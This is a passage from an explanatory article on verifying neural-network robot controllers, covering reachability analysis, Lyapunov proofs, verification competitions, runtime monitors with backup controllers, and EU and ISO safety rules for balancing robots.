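
One way to study this closed loop is reachability analysis. It starts with a set of possible states and works out every state the robot could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these states is a fall, the robot is safe for that length of time. In practice, programs calculate a slightly larger set that is easier to describe, and this can spoil the result. Suppose the lean and the rate both start between −0.1 and 0.1, and the builder uses interval arithmetic at each step:

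| Time | Largest lean according to interval arithmetic | Largest lean actually possible |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 second | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 5 seconds | 2.35 | 0.02 |

The robot has almost stopped wobbling after five seconds, but the calculation can't rule out that it has fallen over. This is the same problem as with the limit of 6 on the power. Interval arithmetic treats every combination of lean and rate as possible, although some never occur, and the error grows with each step. Better programs use shapes that record how the lean and the rate vary together, or divide the starting states into smaller sets.

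### A number that always falls

Reachability analysis covers only a limited time. To prove that the robot stays up forever, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a formula that gives every state a number. The number is zero when the robot is perfectly balanced, positive in every other state, and lower after each step. It works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the ball always moves lower, engineers know it must end up at the bottom without calculating its path.

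For the balancing robot, this formula works:

V = lean² + lean × rate + rate²

A robot at rest with a lean of 0.1 has V = 0.0100. After one step V is 0.0091, and after two it is 0.0083. Putting the robot's equations into the formula shows that V falls by exactly 9% in every step, from any state, which proves that this robot returns to balance.

The proof applies only to this robot. If the robot were top-heavy, so that gravity tipped it three times as strongly, the second equation would become new rate = 0.9 × rate + 0.1 × lean. With the same network and motor limits, a small lean would grow, eventually by about 6% per step, until the robot fell.

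A real motor also has a maximum force, so the robot can't recover if it leans too far. The states from which it does recover are called the region of attraction. A Lyapunov function V can give a safe estimate of this region. For instance, if V falls everywhere that it is below 0.04, a robot that starts there can never leave, because V would have to rise for it to do so.

Finding the formula is the difficult part. For a system as simple as this one, engineers can calculate it directly. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that standard methods also exist for systems described by polynomials, but they become impractical when there are many quantities to track. Researchers therefore train a second neural network as the Lyapunov function, then use a verification program to prove that its value falls everywhere in the region. Some earlier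 versions of this method couldn't prove anything about states very close to balance, where V is nearly zero and a tiny numerical error matters.

### How large are the systems with proofs?

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a complete example on a small system, in which a neural controller holds an iron ball at a set height and three numbers describe the state. A program called dReal proved that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a chosen region, and a separate calculation covered the states closest to balance. The researchers also calculated that the controller works over a larger region than the proof covers, so a proof like this may leave out states that are safe.

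The closed-loop questions that Ladner and colleagues describe involve systems with two to six state variables. In one set, the programs had to check safety certificates for simulated control tasks. A certificate is a claim that a system starting in a given set of states will stay in that set and break no safety limit. Three programs answered all 12 questions, proving six certificates correct and six wrong. Half may have failed because the set includes certificates from both before and after a final round of training.

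Another set of problems, which tests whether a small controller keeps a simulated drone stable, suggests that closed-loop questions can be hard even when the network is tiny. The controller has 275 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as an ACAS Xu network, but only two programs proved any of the cases. The program that came third in the whole competition found eight counterexamples and proved none of the cases.

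The drone questions have also become less realistic in one respect. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the drone's motion followed ordinary physics equations. The 2026 version replaces them with a small network trained to imitate its motion, so that the whole problem consists of ReLU units. A proof of stability therefore applies only to the imitation. To extend it to the simulated drone, someone would also have to prove a limit on how far the imitation can differ from the original equations, and a real drone would differ from those equations too.

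Proofs may exist for systems with more than six state variables, but walking robots have many more than six. A robot with four legs and three joints per leg has 12 joint angles and 12 joint speeds, plus the variables that describe its body's movement. If a program divided each variable's range into ten parts, six variables would give a million combinations and 24 would give 10²⁴. Real programs use better methods, but *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which uses graphics processors to speed up its proofs, still calls verification with many variables an open challenge.

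Controllers that use cameras are even harder to check, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures a robot might see. One group of questions in the 2026 competition avoids this problem by using a second network to draw what a camera would see as an aircraft moves along a taxiway. This network's only inputs are the aircraft's position, its direction and two numbers for changes in the surroundings, so the competing programs have four inputs to consider instead of thousands of pixels. The programs check whether the steering network's output stays within a stated distance of the output of a simple linear formula. Nine programs answered all 60 questions.

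This is a promising use of proof, because it lets engineers work with a formula they can read and still know how wrong it could be. But the proof covers only the pictures that the second network can generate. If that network never generates a picture of a wet taxiway at sunset, the proof doesn't cover those conditions.

### A simpler controller that can take over

Engineers can also make a guarantee by letting the network control the robot but giving a simpler system the power to overrule it. This approach is often called runtime assurance. It requires a monitor, which checks each command before the robot carries it out, and a backup controller that engineers can analyse completely.

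For the balancing robot, the backup could be the formula u = 2 × lean + rate, and the main controller could be a large network that nobody understands. Suppose the backup formula makes V decrease whenever V is below 0.04. The monitor uses the robot's equations to predict V after the network's next command. It allows the command if V would stay at or below 0.04, and otherwise uses the backup.

Suppose the lean and the rate are both 0.10, so V is 0.030. The network outputs u = −1, which would drive the wheels the wrong way and raise the lean to 0.11, the rate to 0.21 and V to 0.079. The monitor rejects that command and uses the backup's command of 0.30 instead, and V falls to 0.027.

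Under this arrangement, V can never go above 0.04, whatever the network does, because the monitor rejects every command that would take it there and the backup always lowers it. The lean therefore never exceeds about 0.23. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so a builder can guarantee this limit without understanding the network, and the guarantee still holds after the network is retrained.

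The guarantee holds only if the equations match the robot, the sensors measure the lean correctly, and no push is strong enough to send V past 0.04 in one step. The backup also limits what the robot can do. If a monitor on Spot allowed only movements from which a simple backup could recover, it might block the difficult steps that Boston Dynamics added the network to handle.

Some rules are also too complicated for a simple monitor. A monitor can easily limit how fast a robot arm moves or how high it lifts an object. But to stop the arm from putting a metal fork in a blender, the monitor would have to recognise the fork in a camera image, which would probably require another neural network.

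### Why a balancing robot can't just stop

In many machines, the backup can simply cut the power. A factory arm bolted to the floor can then brake and hold still. But cutting the power to a robot that has to balance may cause the accident the backup is meant to prevent. With the motor off, the lean of the balancing robot in the example would grow from 0.10 to 0.15 after one second, 0.34 after two and 0.87 after three.

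A draft standard from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines the machines it covers as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write the standard, describes designing safety systems for machines that can lose their balance as a unique challenge.

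A legged robot could stop more safely by crouching or sitting down first, but this requires power, working joints and a controller that can keep the robot balanced on the way down, perhaps on a staircase or while it holds a box. If the walking network has failed, a second controller has to manage the crouch using only the robot's own legs, without the invisible force that ARC Raiders can use to hold up a falling machine. Engineers then have to show that this second controller works from any position in which the first might fail, which again requires estimating a region of attraction.

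### What the rules ask for

The main European law for robots sold as machines is the Machinery Regulation. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), it applies from 20 January 2027. Makers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" will have to log decisions that matter for safety and make sure people can still intervene.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but Baker McKenzie (2025) lists six categories that need an outside assessor. They include safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example might be a network that detects people near a robot and slows it down.

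It is less clear whether this covers a network that controls a robot's walking. Such a network usually stays fixed after training, so one could argue that it doesn't evolve. But Intertek (2025), a testing company, considers a network self-evolving because its behaviour developed during training. That reading would cover most machine learning that performs a safety function. It is Intertek's interpretation of the law, however, and the company sells the kind of testing that a broad interpretation would require. Under a passage of the regulation quoted by IBF Solutions, manufacturers should consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifetime. This wording fits a machine that keeps learning after it is sold better than one that has stopped.

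It is also uncertain whether walking is a safety function. A walking network is meant to move the robot, not to protect people, although people could get hurt if it fails. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reduces this uncertainty under a different law, the AI Act. Its definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, whatever its purpose. A network that keeps a heavy robot upright near workers would seem to meet that definition. The category that Baker McKenzie describes is worded more narrowly.

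The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also changed which law sets the technical requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main requirements for high-risk AI in machines will become part of the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the AI Act. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but not the start of the Machinery Regulation. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* points out that manufacturers therefore have to prepare for January 2027 without yet having the detailed AI requirements. Until specific standards exist, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science and technology.

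Critics worry that this will weaken protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change "so concerning" because AI now does work that mechanical guards and human judgement used to do. Taylor Wessing notes that the level of protection is supposed to stay equivalent. Whether it does will depend largely on requirements the EU has not yet published.

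International standards deal with more specific machines. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation. ISO is developing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance. In its proposal, ISO says that no existing standard covers these robots and that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around. Work on the new standard began in July 2025, and it was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots with legs or wheels in workplaces that keep the public out, so it would apply to a balancing robot in a warehouse but not to one in a family's home.

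ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, is a technical report on AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that prevent accidents. It discusses both AI inside a safety function and ordinary safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine. The monitor and the backup are based on the second idea. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

These law firms, testing companies and standards bodies describe no requirement for mechanistic understanding. Manufacturers have to identify hazards, keep records, allow people to intervene and, in some cases, convince an outside assessor. Intertek suggests they start by asking which AI functions can affect safety, how the machine behaves when the AI is wrong or unavailable, and how they will control updates. A company can answer all of these questions with tests, limits on the commands and a reliable backup.

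The duty to log decisions comes closest to requiring an explanation. A log of what the robot sensed and what the network commanded would let investigators replay an accident in a simulator, as Boston Dynamics does with Spot's falls. Social Europe also calls for companies to be able to trace and investigate failures. Investigators could learn from such a log that a robot fell because its foot slipped and the network commanded too long a step, without learning how the network arrived at that command.
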